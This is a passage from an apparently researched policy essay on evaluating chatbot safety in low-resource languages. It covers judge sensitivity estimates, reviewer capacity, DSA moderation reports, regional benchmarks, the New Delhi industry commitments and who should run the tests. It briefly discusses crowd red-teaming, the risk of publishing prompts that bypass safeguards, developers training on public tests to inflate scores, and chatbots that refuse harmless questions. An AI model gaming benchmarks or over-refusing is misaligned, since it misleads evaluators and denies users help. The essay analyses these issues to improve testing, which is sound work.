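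The developer also has to correct for how it drew the sample. Suppose reviewers label 100 of the 350 flagged answers and 500 of the 9,650 passed answers in the batch of 10,000. They find 43 harmful answers in the first group and eight in the second. Each flagged answer in the sample represents 3.5 in the batch, and each passed answer represents 19.3, so the estimate is about 150 harmful answers caught and 154 missed, or a sensitivity of 49%. Without this correction, the estimated sensitivity would be 43 out of 51, or 84%. The corrected figure is still uncertain because it depends on only eight missed answers. Allowing for chance in that number alone, the true sensitivity could be from about 33% to 70%. Labelling more passed answers would narrow this range much more than labelling more flagged ones.

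*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* recommends that whenever researchers use an LLM judge in a low-resource language, people also evaluate at least a small subset of the data, with statistical confidence estimates. By the arithmetic above, a small subset is enough to detect a judge that often disagrees with people, but not to show that a judge catches dangerous answers.

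### Scarce reviewers, difficult material and delay

The most serious practical objection is that too few people can do this work. In the example, reviewers read 1,033 conversations, including the random audit, which takes about 34 hours at two minutes each. For a service with a million Swahili conversations a day, reviewing the same share would take about 430 people reading for eight hours a day. Hiring 430 Swahili-speaking nurses would take them away from patients, so the developer would have to escalate a much smaller share.

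It would help if a general reviewer read each case first and sent only the medical claims to a nurse or pharmacist. People without medical degrees can also know things that developers don't. Tech Policy Press describes how Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, created a set of tests called Samiksha with India's community health workers. The workers supplied the terms people use when they ask about health and explained how long they like answers to be. But companies consulted outside experts only sporadically, and often as an afterthought.

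A reviewer who speaks the language may still misunderstand an unfamiliar dialect. For example, a Swahili speaker from Nairobi could misread slang from Dar es Salaam. The survey of AI judges therefore advises researchers to record reviewers' language skills, subject expertise, and the population they represent. An escalation system could use the same records to send each case to someone from the right region.

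Reviewers also see much more harmful material than users do, because the system selects it for them. In a language with only a few reviewers, the same people read all of it, and there may be nobody to relieve them. A reviewer paid a fixed sum per case has a reason to hurry, and may stop at the opening warning of an answer that becomes harmful further down. Hourly pay removes that incentive. At the $19–54 an hour that RTP-LX paid its professionals, the 34 hours in the example would cost about $650–1,860. The developer would also have to budget for training, breaks and psychological support.

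Most human review comes too late for the person who asked the question, so it mainly protects later users. Meta's median time to act on a user's notice was 9.2 hours, and the mother will probably have given the medicine long before that. For the riskiest questions, the chatbot could respond to a low confidence score immediately by withholding the dose and telling the mother to check the label or ask a pharmacist. That would protect her from a wrong answer, but it would also withhold many correct ones.

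Reviewers will disagree, as Korea's four did in the joint government test. If three reviewers are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote is right 97% of the time, at three times the cost. Voting works less well when reviewers disagree about values or local customs, because it reduces a real difference of opinion to a single label. An AI judge may not be a good tiebreaker either. The same survey cites 2024 research by Hada and colleagues, in which GPT-4 tended to give higher scores when people's opinions differed. This tendency was strongest in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts.

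Privacy is harder to protect in a small language community, where a reviewer might recognise the user from the details of a conversation. Removing names may not be enough, so the developer may have to ask for consent or assign a reviewer from another town.

Translating conversations into English and having a model judge them is cheaper than review by native speakers. A verdict from GPT-6 at low reasoning effort costs about 1.2 cents, according to *JEV-as-a-Judge*, while two minutes of a reviewer's time costs 63 cents to $1.80 at the RTP-LX rates. Translation would add to the cost of the model's verdict, but the total would probably still be far below the cost of a reviewer. Lemofouet's team also found that translating first worked better than using a multilingual classifier for most low-resource languages. But a translation error, such as turning smallpox into syphilis, changes the answer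 being judged, and GPT-4o sometimes changed its verdict after translation. Developers could have the model judge both versions and send the case to a native speaker when the verdicts differ.

### What social media companies already report

Meta, which also develops AI models, describes an escalation system for Facebook. Its technology removes some content automatically and selects other content for human review based on how severe it is, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. Reviewers often specialise in a region or policy area, and some have a tool that highlights local slurs. In the first half of 2025, automation accounted for 81% of removals of ordinary posts in the EU. The share was 99% for spam, 49% for hateful conduct and 11% for violence and incitement, so people made most of the removals in the last two categories, where context matters.

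Companies publish these details because of the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. Article 42 requires very large platforms and search engines to report how many people moderate content in each official EU language. They must also describe the moderators' "qualifications and linguistic expertise" and the training and support they receive, as DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) explains. Article 42 also requires indicators of accuracy by language. These services report twice a year, and according to the European Commission, the first reports in a common format came out in February 2026.

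Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined those reports for eight platforms. The template asks for accuracy and recall, another word for sensitivity, in all 24 official languages. The results below are the companies' own overall figures for their automated systems:

| Platform | Breakdown provided | Accuracy | Recall |
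|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 24 languages | 100% | 52% |
| Instagram | 24 languages | 100% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 22 languages | 99% | 87% |
| X | 7 languages | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| TikTok | By country | 91.8% | 93.8% |
| Snapchat | By country | 84% | 95% |
| YouTube (excluding advertisements) | By country | 98.9% | 0.15% |
| Pinterest | None | 92% | 93% |

Facebook's automated systems missed almost half of what they should have caught, about the same share as the judge in the worked example. Their accuracy still rounds to 100% because most posts are harmless. A law that required only accuracy figures would not have revealed the miss rate.

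The figures are hard to compare across companies. YouTube's recall is so low that the company may have counted something different from the others. Trujillo and colleagues describe LinkedIn's figures inconsistently, as broken down by language in one passage and by country in another. Snapchat reported by country because it does not generally track the language of its content, so a figure for Belgium cannot show whether moderation is worse in Dutch or in French.

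Staff figures show the gaps more directly. Euronews (2024) reported that TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024 but none dedicated to Maltese or Irish. Six people covered Estonian, and eight covered Croatian and also handled Serbian posts. By December 2024, TikTok's EU total had fallen to 5,807, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok's latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*. Headcounts by language can mislead because companies may count a moderator once for each language the person speaks. In the later reports, X listed more moderators proficient in English than it had in total, and YouTube listed 6,024 as "language-agnostic" without explaining the term.

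Outsiders cannot easily check the summaries against individual cases. The Act also created a public database of moderation decisions, but *Trading nuance for scale?*, an analysis of 439 million entries, found that the database lacks data on language.

An AI developer could publish the same kind of table for its chatbot, with the number of reviewers and the judge's sensitivity in each language. It would need to measure sensitivity against native speakers' labels and state how many harmful answers the measurement included. It should also choose the languages from its own usage records, because the Act requires figures only for official EU languages, which exclude Arabic and Turkish even though millions of people in Europe speak them.

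## Regional evaluation capacity and who is obliged to support it

A developer that wants Swahili-speaking nurses to review its chatbot's answers has to find them, and a health ministry that wants to check the developer's claims needs the same people. Both depend on regional evaluation capacity. Government agencies, industry bodies, community projects and developers' partnerships already supply some of it. The main international promise to support more, which AI companies made in New Delhi in February 2026, is voluntary.

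### What an evaluator needs

An evaluator needs people who know both the language and the subject. In Tech Policy Press, Aliya Bhatia, Marlena Wisniak and two colleagues give the example of a chatbot that offers information on reproductive health in Tagalog. Testing its general Tagalog shows little about whether it can handle the questions that people in the Philippines ask, or the social barriers they face. Local people also need to write the tests. A health test translated from English may contain few questions about tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in parts of the West.

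Computing is less of an obstacle for evaluation than for training. The United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), but an evaluator needs only enough to collect a model's answers. A closed model runs on the developer's machines, and the evaluator pays for each answer. An institute that wants to run a large open-weight model itself needs its own hardware or access to a public facility. India is getting a supercomputer that will be open to universities, start-ups and government, according to *The Big Picture* (The Asia Group, 2026), a consultancy's account of the New Delhi summit.

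Access is harder to secure. Anyone can test a finished product, but outsiders need the developer's permission to test a model before release or without its safety classifiers, and the developer can withdraw that permission. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, told the summit that every government and hospital using AI needs access to the "turn-on and turn-off button". The argument suits his business, since Mistral competes with the American companies, but it also applies to evaluators who can reach a model only through an account the developer can close.

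Funding has to continue after the tests are written, because a single grant could pay for writing the prompts and leave no money for using them. Suppose an institute has 4,200 prompts, and two native speakers spend two minutes each on every answer. Labelling one model's answers would take 280 hours and cost about $5,300–15,100 at the rates that RTP-LX paid its professionals. Testing five models four times a year would cost roughly $106,000–302,000 annually.

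The Asia Group also reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a $3 billion global fund for AI at the summit. One per cent of that would cover the higher of these labelling costs at about 100 institutes for a year.

### What existing projects have produced

In March 2026, the GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators, and Zindi, a platform for data scientists, invited people across Africa to make language models misbehave in African languages. The 320 participants made more than 42,000 submissions. On 29 July, the organisers published the 4,216 that survived validation as the African Trust and Safety LLM Benchmark, according to Tech.Africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* (2026). Unsafe medical advice accounts for 7.7% of the tests. The last column below assumes that this share is the same in every language:

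| Language | Share of tests | Approximate number | Medical tests, if evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 33.4% | 1,408 | 108 |
| Hausa | 21.6% | 911 | 70 |
| Yoruba | 14.1% | 594 | 46 |
| Igbo | 9.3% | 392 | 30 |
| Zulu | 6.4% | 270 | 21 |
| Afrikaans | 3.7% | 156 | 12 |
| Amharic | 3.3% | 139 | 11 |
| Akan | 3.2% | 135 | 10 |

The shares add up to only 95%, and Tech.Africa does not explain the rest. Even so, the benchmark gives developers far more Swahili material than most could have found a year earlier. It has much less material in Akan. A model that passed all ten medical tests in Akan could still fail about a quarter of similar prompts, at 95% confidence, compared with about 3% in Swahili.

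The published material has no scores for any model, so it does not show which ones are unsafe. The organisers kept about one submission in ten, but that is not the attack success rate, because they may have rejected others as duplicates or as unclear. The tests are deliberate attacks, unlike the mother's innocent question about paracetamol. Because the tests are now public, a developer could train on them and get a better score without making its model safer on new prompts.

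Samiksha, an Indian evaluation project that began in 2025, starts with questions people might actually ask. Microsoft, the Collective Intelligence Project and Karya, an Indian organisation with a large network of data workers, built it. In the full report, *Samiksha*, Bhat, Hamna and colleagues call it the first large-scale, community-driven evaluation of Indian language models. The team interviewed civil society organisations with expertise in fields such as health, education and agriculture, and used the interviews to decide which subjects and types of question to include. Data workers who knew the local languages then helped build a much larger set of questions.

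The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* reports that the work produced more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and six fields, with over 100,000 human ratings. Karya gives a lower figure of over 20,000 and reports that CHI 2026, a research conference on how people use computers, accepted a paper on the first pilot.

The community health workers who advised the project, known in India as Accredited Social Health Activists, also know what keeps patients from getting information, which a developer could not easily learn from a translated test. Samiksha's ratings could also help check AI judges. It averages about 2,300 questions per language, and in the earlier example of native-speaker checks, a developer needed about 1,900 random answers to measure a judge's sensitivity to within ten points. But the ratings would be useful for this only if the raters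 recorded whether an answer was harmful, as well as whether they liked it.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, brought together over 350 participants from nine Asian countries to test language models for stereotypes in regional languages. The Frontier Model Forum reports that participants drew out more than 1,000 stereotypes and found geographic, ethnic and gender biases affecting particular communities. The count shows that the models had absorbed many local prejudices, but without the number of attempts it does not show how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

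The Forum calls government AI institutes "natural partners" for developers in this work. The institutes have public funding and local roots, can bring together experts who are native speakers, and can provide secure facilities for tests on weapons and cyberattacks. The Forum also wants shared infrastructure for such tests, with controlled access. It represents the industry, and developers are more comfortable with partnership than inspection, but its practical case is sound because a university department could hardly offer the same security.

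Developers have begun to build regional tests of their own. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes 2,278 questions on Indian culture in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The 261 Indian experts who worked on it wrote the questions in those languages instead of translating them. For each question, they listed what a good answer should include or avoid and gave each item a number of points. A model then checks the answer against the list:

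score = points for criteria met / total points available

This narrows the AI judge's task to looking for specific facts instead of forming an overall opinion. But adding up points can hide a dangerous mistake. Suppose an expert in Dar es Salaam gave the paracetamol question four points for the right dose, three for the daily limit, two for signs that the child needs a doctor and one for clear language. An answer with the wrong dose but everything else right would score 6 out of 10, while one with only the right dose and clear language would score 5. A medical version would need a rule that a wrong dose fails the whole answer.

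IndQA tests cultural knowledge in ten fields, including food, history, law and religion but not medicine. OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models failed at the time, so a low score overstates how often a model would fail on typical questions. The questions differ between languages, so OpenAI warns against using the scores to rank languages. The test is better suited to OpenAI's stated purpose of tracking whether its models improve over time.

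Anthropic (2026) announced on 16 February that it was working with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project on tests of locally relevant tasks in fields such as agriculture and law. Two Indian non-profits, Digital Green and Adalat AI, are supplying experts. Anthropic intends to make the tests public. Both main partners also helped to build Samiksha, so the same few organisations support both a public project and a developer. This spreads their experience, but they may find it harder to criticise a company that is also a client.

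The four ways of supplying capacity have different strengths:

| Supplier | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Public funding and secure facilities | They usually depend on developers for access to unreleased models |
| Industry consortia | Competing companies can agree on one test | Members influence which languages and harms come first |
| Community projects | Speakers choose the questions and recognise local harms | Funding may end once the test exists |
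| Developers' partnerships | Full access, and a direct route to fixing the model | The company chooses the languages, the partners and what to publish |

### What the companies promised in New Delhi

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026. They are separate from the New Delhi Declaration, a non-binding statement by governments and international organisations. The Asia Group lists 11 companies and groups behind the commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. Amazon and Cohere are missing from the list in Hindustan Times' *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. Neither list includes Mistral, whose models many people use in languages the company did not officially support, or any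 Chinese developer.

The companies made two commitments. The first is to publish statistics on how people use AI, drawn from anonymised and combined data, by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027. The second is to assess multilingual capabilities on "a subset of languages and cultural contexts", according to The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI* (2026). The companies keep "flexibility" over which tools and benchmarks they use and which AI systems they test first, and they will work with local organisations on tests for under-represented languages.

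Mint (2026) describes the framework as an attempt to move companies from broad pledges to measurable outcomes. The language commitment, as the newspapers quote it, contains little that can be measured. It sets no minimum number of languages, and the reported deadline applies only to the usage statistics. Hindustan Times writes that the subset will consist of under-represented languages, but in the wording reported by The Indian Express and Mint, under-representation matters only for the work with local organisations. On that reading, a company could fulfil the evaluation part by testing one model's general knowledge in French and Spanish.

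The pledge is also about "capabilities". A company could show that its model understands Yoruba well without testing whether it gives harmful answers in Yoruba. A better score on a Swahili exam would be welcome for the mother in Dar es Salaam, but it would not show how often the chatbot gives the wrong dose.

The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process. The G7 countries support its reporting framework, which is voluntary. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* announced in March 2026 that a second version was coming. In a Brookings Institution study of the first round of reports, Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026) found that the framework's flexibility let many kinds of organisation take part but made their reports hard to compare. For example, one company could report progress by describing tests in 30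 languages with native speakers, and another by writing that it had "expanded coverage".

The new version could fix this with one standard table. For each language, a company would state how many safety prompts it used, who wrote them, who or what graded the answers, how often the grader caught harmful answers, and the result. If the company had nothing to report for a language, such as Swahili, it would have to leave that row blank.

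Reactions to the commitments were mixed. Bhatia and colleagues call them a massive step forward because the companies have now publicly accepted that tests in English are not enough. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, told Nolan that having any commitments at all was a good sign and that he hoped for binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, objected that the official outcome left out child safety, national security and loss of control, which had been urgent subjects in informal discussions. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, rejected centralised global oversight in his speech, so a binding agreement that included the United States looked unlikely at the time.

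### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published since

OpenAI's June 2026 adoption figures are the kind of usage statistics the first commitment calls for, and they include users' main languages. They show where evaluation is needed but contain no evaluation results. IndQA does not count as follow-up because OpenAI released it three months before the summit.

Anthropic's announcement also came three days before the signing. It describes an effort since mid-2025 to collect better training data in ten Indian languages: Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Telugu, Tamil, Punjabi, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam and Urdu. The company reports that this improved its models but gives no figures. Of the ten, only Hindi is among the seven languages in which Anthropic later tested Claude Opus 5 with harmful requests. Better understanding of a language can bring more harmful answers, as it did in Anyanwu's Yoruba tests,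 so safety results for the other nine languages are more important now than they were before.

Cohere reported multilingual safety results for Tiny Aya. However, The Asia Group lists Cohere's multilingual models among the launches at the summit, so they were not a response to the commitments.

### When a law would require tests by language

Article 42 of the EU's Digital Services Act names the languages that the largest platforms must cover when they report on content moderation. Facebook and others have published miss rates as a result, which shows that such a duty is workable. However, the duty covers platform moderation, which is a different exercise from testing the safety of a chatbot's answers.

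A law could also require developers to assess serious risks without specifying which languages to test. The regulator would then decide, in effect, how many languages the law covered. A company could comply without a single Swahili prompt if the regulator accepted English results as evidence about the whole model, but it would have to test in dozens of languages if the regulator asked for evidence from each large market.

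Other laws might require companies to publish a safety plan and follow it. A promise to test in 20 languages would then be enforceable. But a company that promised less would have less to comply with, so the law could discourage ambitious plans unless it also set a minimum.

These distinctions help interpret the EU's rules and Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois. The important questions about each are whether a company could meet every requirement by testing only in English, and who could object if it did.

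Even an explicit duty to test would not fully answer Olofsson's objection that companies can deploy systems that are unreliable in some languages. A company could run the required Swahili test, publish a bad result and release the model anyway. To prevent that, a law would need to set a standard for the model to meet in each language, or give a regulator the power to restrict the model's use in a particular language.

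### Who should run the tests

Developers can test a model months before anyone outside the company sees it. They can switch the safety classifiers on and off, read real conversations and fix faults before release. IndQA shows that they can also recruit hundreds of local experts. An outside team that needs four months to write prompts, collect answers and label them may publish its results after the developer has replaced the model.

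Bhatia and colleagues accept that companies will go on testing their own models, but they want independent tests alongside. Their argument is about incentives. A company that chooses the languages, the testers and the results it publishes has little reason to look where it expects to do badly. Some companies now give outside researchers special access, but still select who gets it. The essay therefore asks for three changes:

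1. Organisations at arm's length from the companies should carry out evaluations, with human rights groups, regulators and government AI institutes helping to set up the system.
2. Companies should regularly publish detailed results of their own tests, even if they choose to act on only some of them, and tell the communities that helped what has improved.
3. Companies should promise not to penalise or threaten researchers who test their models in good faith.

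The last of these copies a practice from software security, where many companies promise not to sue people who look for weaknesses and report them responsibly. AI researchers need similar protection because a safety test can look just like an attack. A doctor in Lagos who sends a chatbot 200 dangerous medical questions in Yoruba may have her account closed.

Publishing results also carries a risk, since attackers anywhere can use a list of prompts that bypass a model's safeguards in Hausa. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping such prompts private, which need not conflict with independent testing. Researchers could send the prompts to the developer first, allow a fixed time for a fix, and then publish the failure rate for each language without the prompts.

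A more basic worry is that outsiders will find faults and nobody will fix them. This is closely related to the control gap that Adan and colleagues describe. Bhatia's team cites Trust & Safety Foundation research, which found that civil society groups distrust technology companies partly because the companies rarely consult them and do not follow through.

How much each arrangement achieves depends on both the faults it finds and the share that the developer then fixes. Suppose a model has 100 serious faults in Swahili:

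| Who tests | Faults found | Share of those fixed | Faults fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 40 | 75% | 30 |
| Outside team, which the developer can ignore | 80 | 10% | 8 |
| Outside team, to which the developer must respond | 80 | 60% | 48 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how both sides can be right. Independent testers may find twice as many faults as the developer's own team and still protect fewer people if the developer can ignore their findings. If the developer had to respond, they could protect many more people than its own team would alone. This duty could be modest, such as having to state within 60 days whether it had fixed each serious fault and, if not, why.

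Buyers already have some of this power. Even without a new law, a health ministry can refuse to pay for a chatbot that fails a Swahili test. Bhatia's team points to work by AI researcher Roya Pakzad on presenting test results so that officials without technical training can use them when they buy or deploy a system. BODH, a national platform India has launched to check AI models against health data while protecting patients' privacy, could provide such results. But purchasing decisions do little for people who use free chatbots on their own phones.

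### Evidence that regional capacity improves models

Most of the projects above can report how many questions they wrote or how many people took part, but these numbers don't measure whether a model became safer. If models released in 2027 do better on the GSMA and Zindi benchmark than those released in 2026, the benchmark may have helped, but developers may also have trained on its prompts, or the models may have improved in every language for other reasons.

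A controlled experiment could separate these explanations. Take 30 languages with little safety testing and divide them at random into three groups of ten. For the first group, local experts write safety tests and the developer receives them. For the second, the developer receives the same number of tests translated from English. For the third, it receives nothing until after its next release. In all 30 languages, other speakers write a private test that the developer never sees, and native speakers label the answers before and after the release without knowing which model wrote them. With invented results, the comparison might look like this:

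| Tests the developer received | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locally written | 12% | 5% | −7 points |
| Translated from English | 12% | 7% | −5 points |
| None | 12% | 9% | −3 points |

The third group shows how much the model would have improved anyway. Subtracting its change from the other groups' changes gives an effect of four points for local tests and two for translated ones. The two-point difference is the part that depends on local knowledge.

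Ten languages per group would be enough to detect the first effect but not the last difference. If the change had a standard deviation of three points across languages, the margin of error for a comparison between two groups of ten would be about 2.6 points. An 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference would require about 35 languages per group. A cheaper design would randomly assign subject areas within each language. For example, the developer might receive local tests on medicine but not asylum in Swahili, and on asylum but not medicine in Hausa.

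Safety training can carry over from one language to another, and a correction in Hindi might also help Urdu. That would make the local tests look less effective than they were, so closely related languages should be in the same group. The labels should also record whether the model refused harmless questions, since a chatbot that refused everything would otherwise appear to have improved. If the testers found a fault that could kill someone, they would have to report it at once, whichever group the language was in.

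Developers would have to cooperate, because only they can use the tests to change their models. The signatories could run such a trial before the Geneva summit as part of their promised work with local organisations. If locally written tests reduced harm no more than translated ones, companies could cover more languages for the same money by translating. The remaining arguments for regional capacity would then be independence and control.
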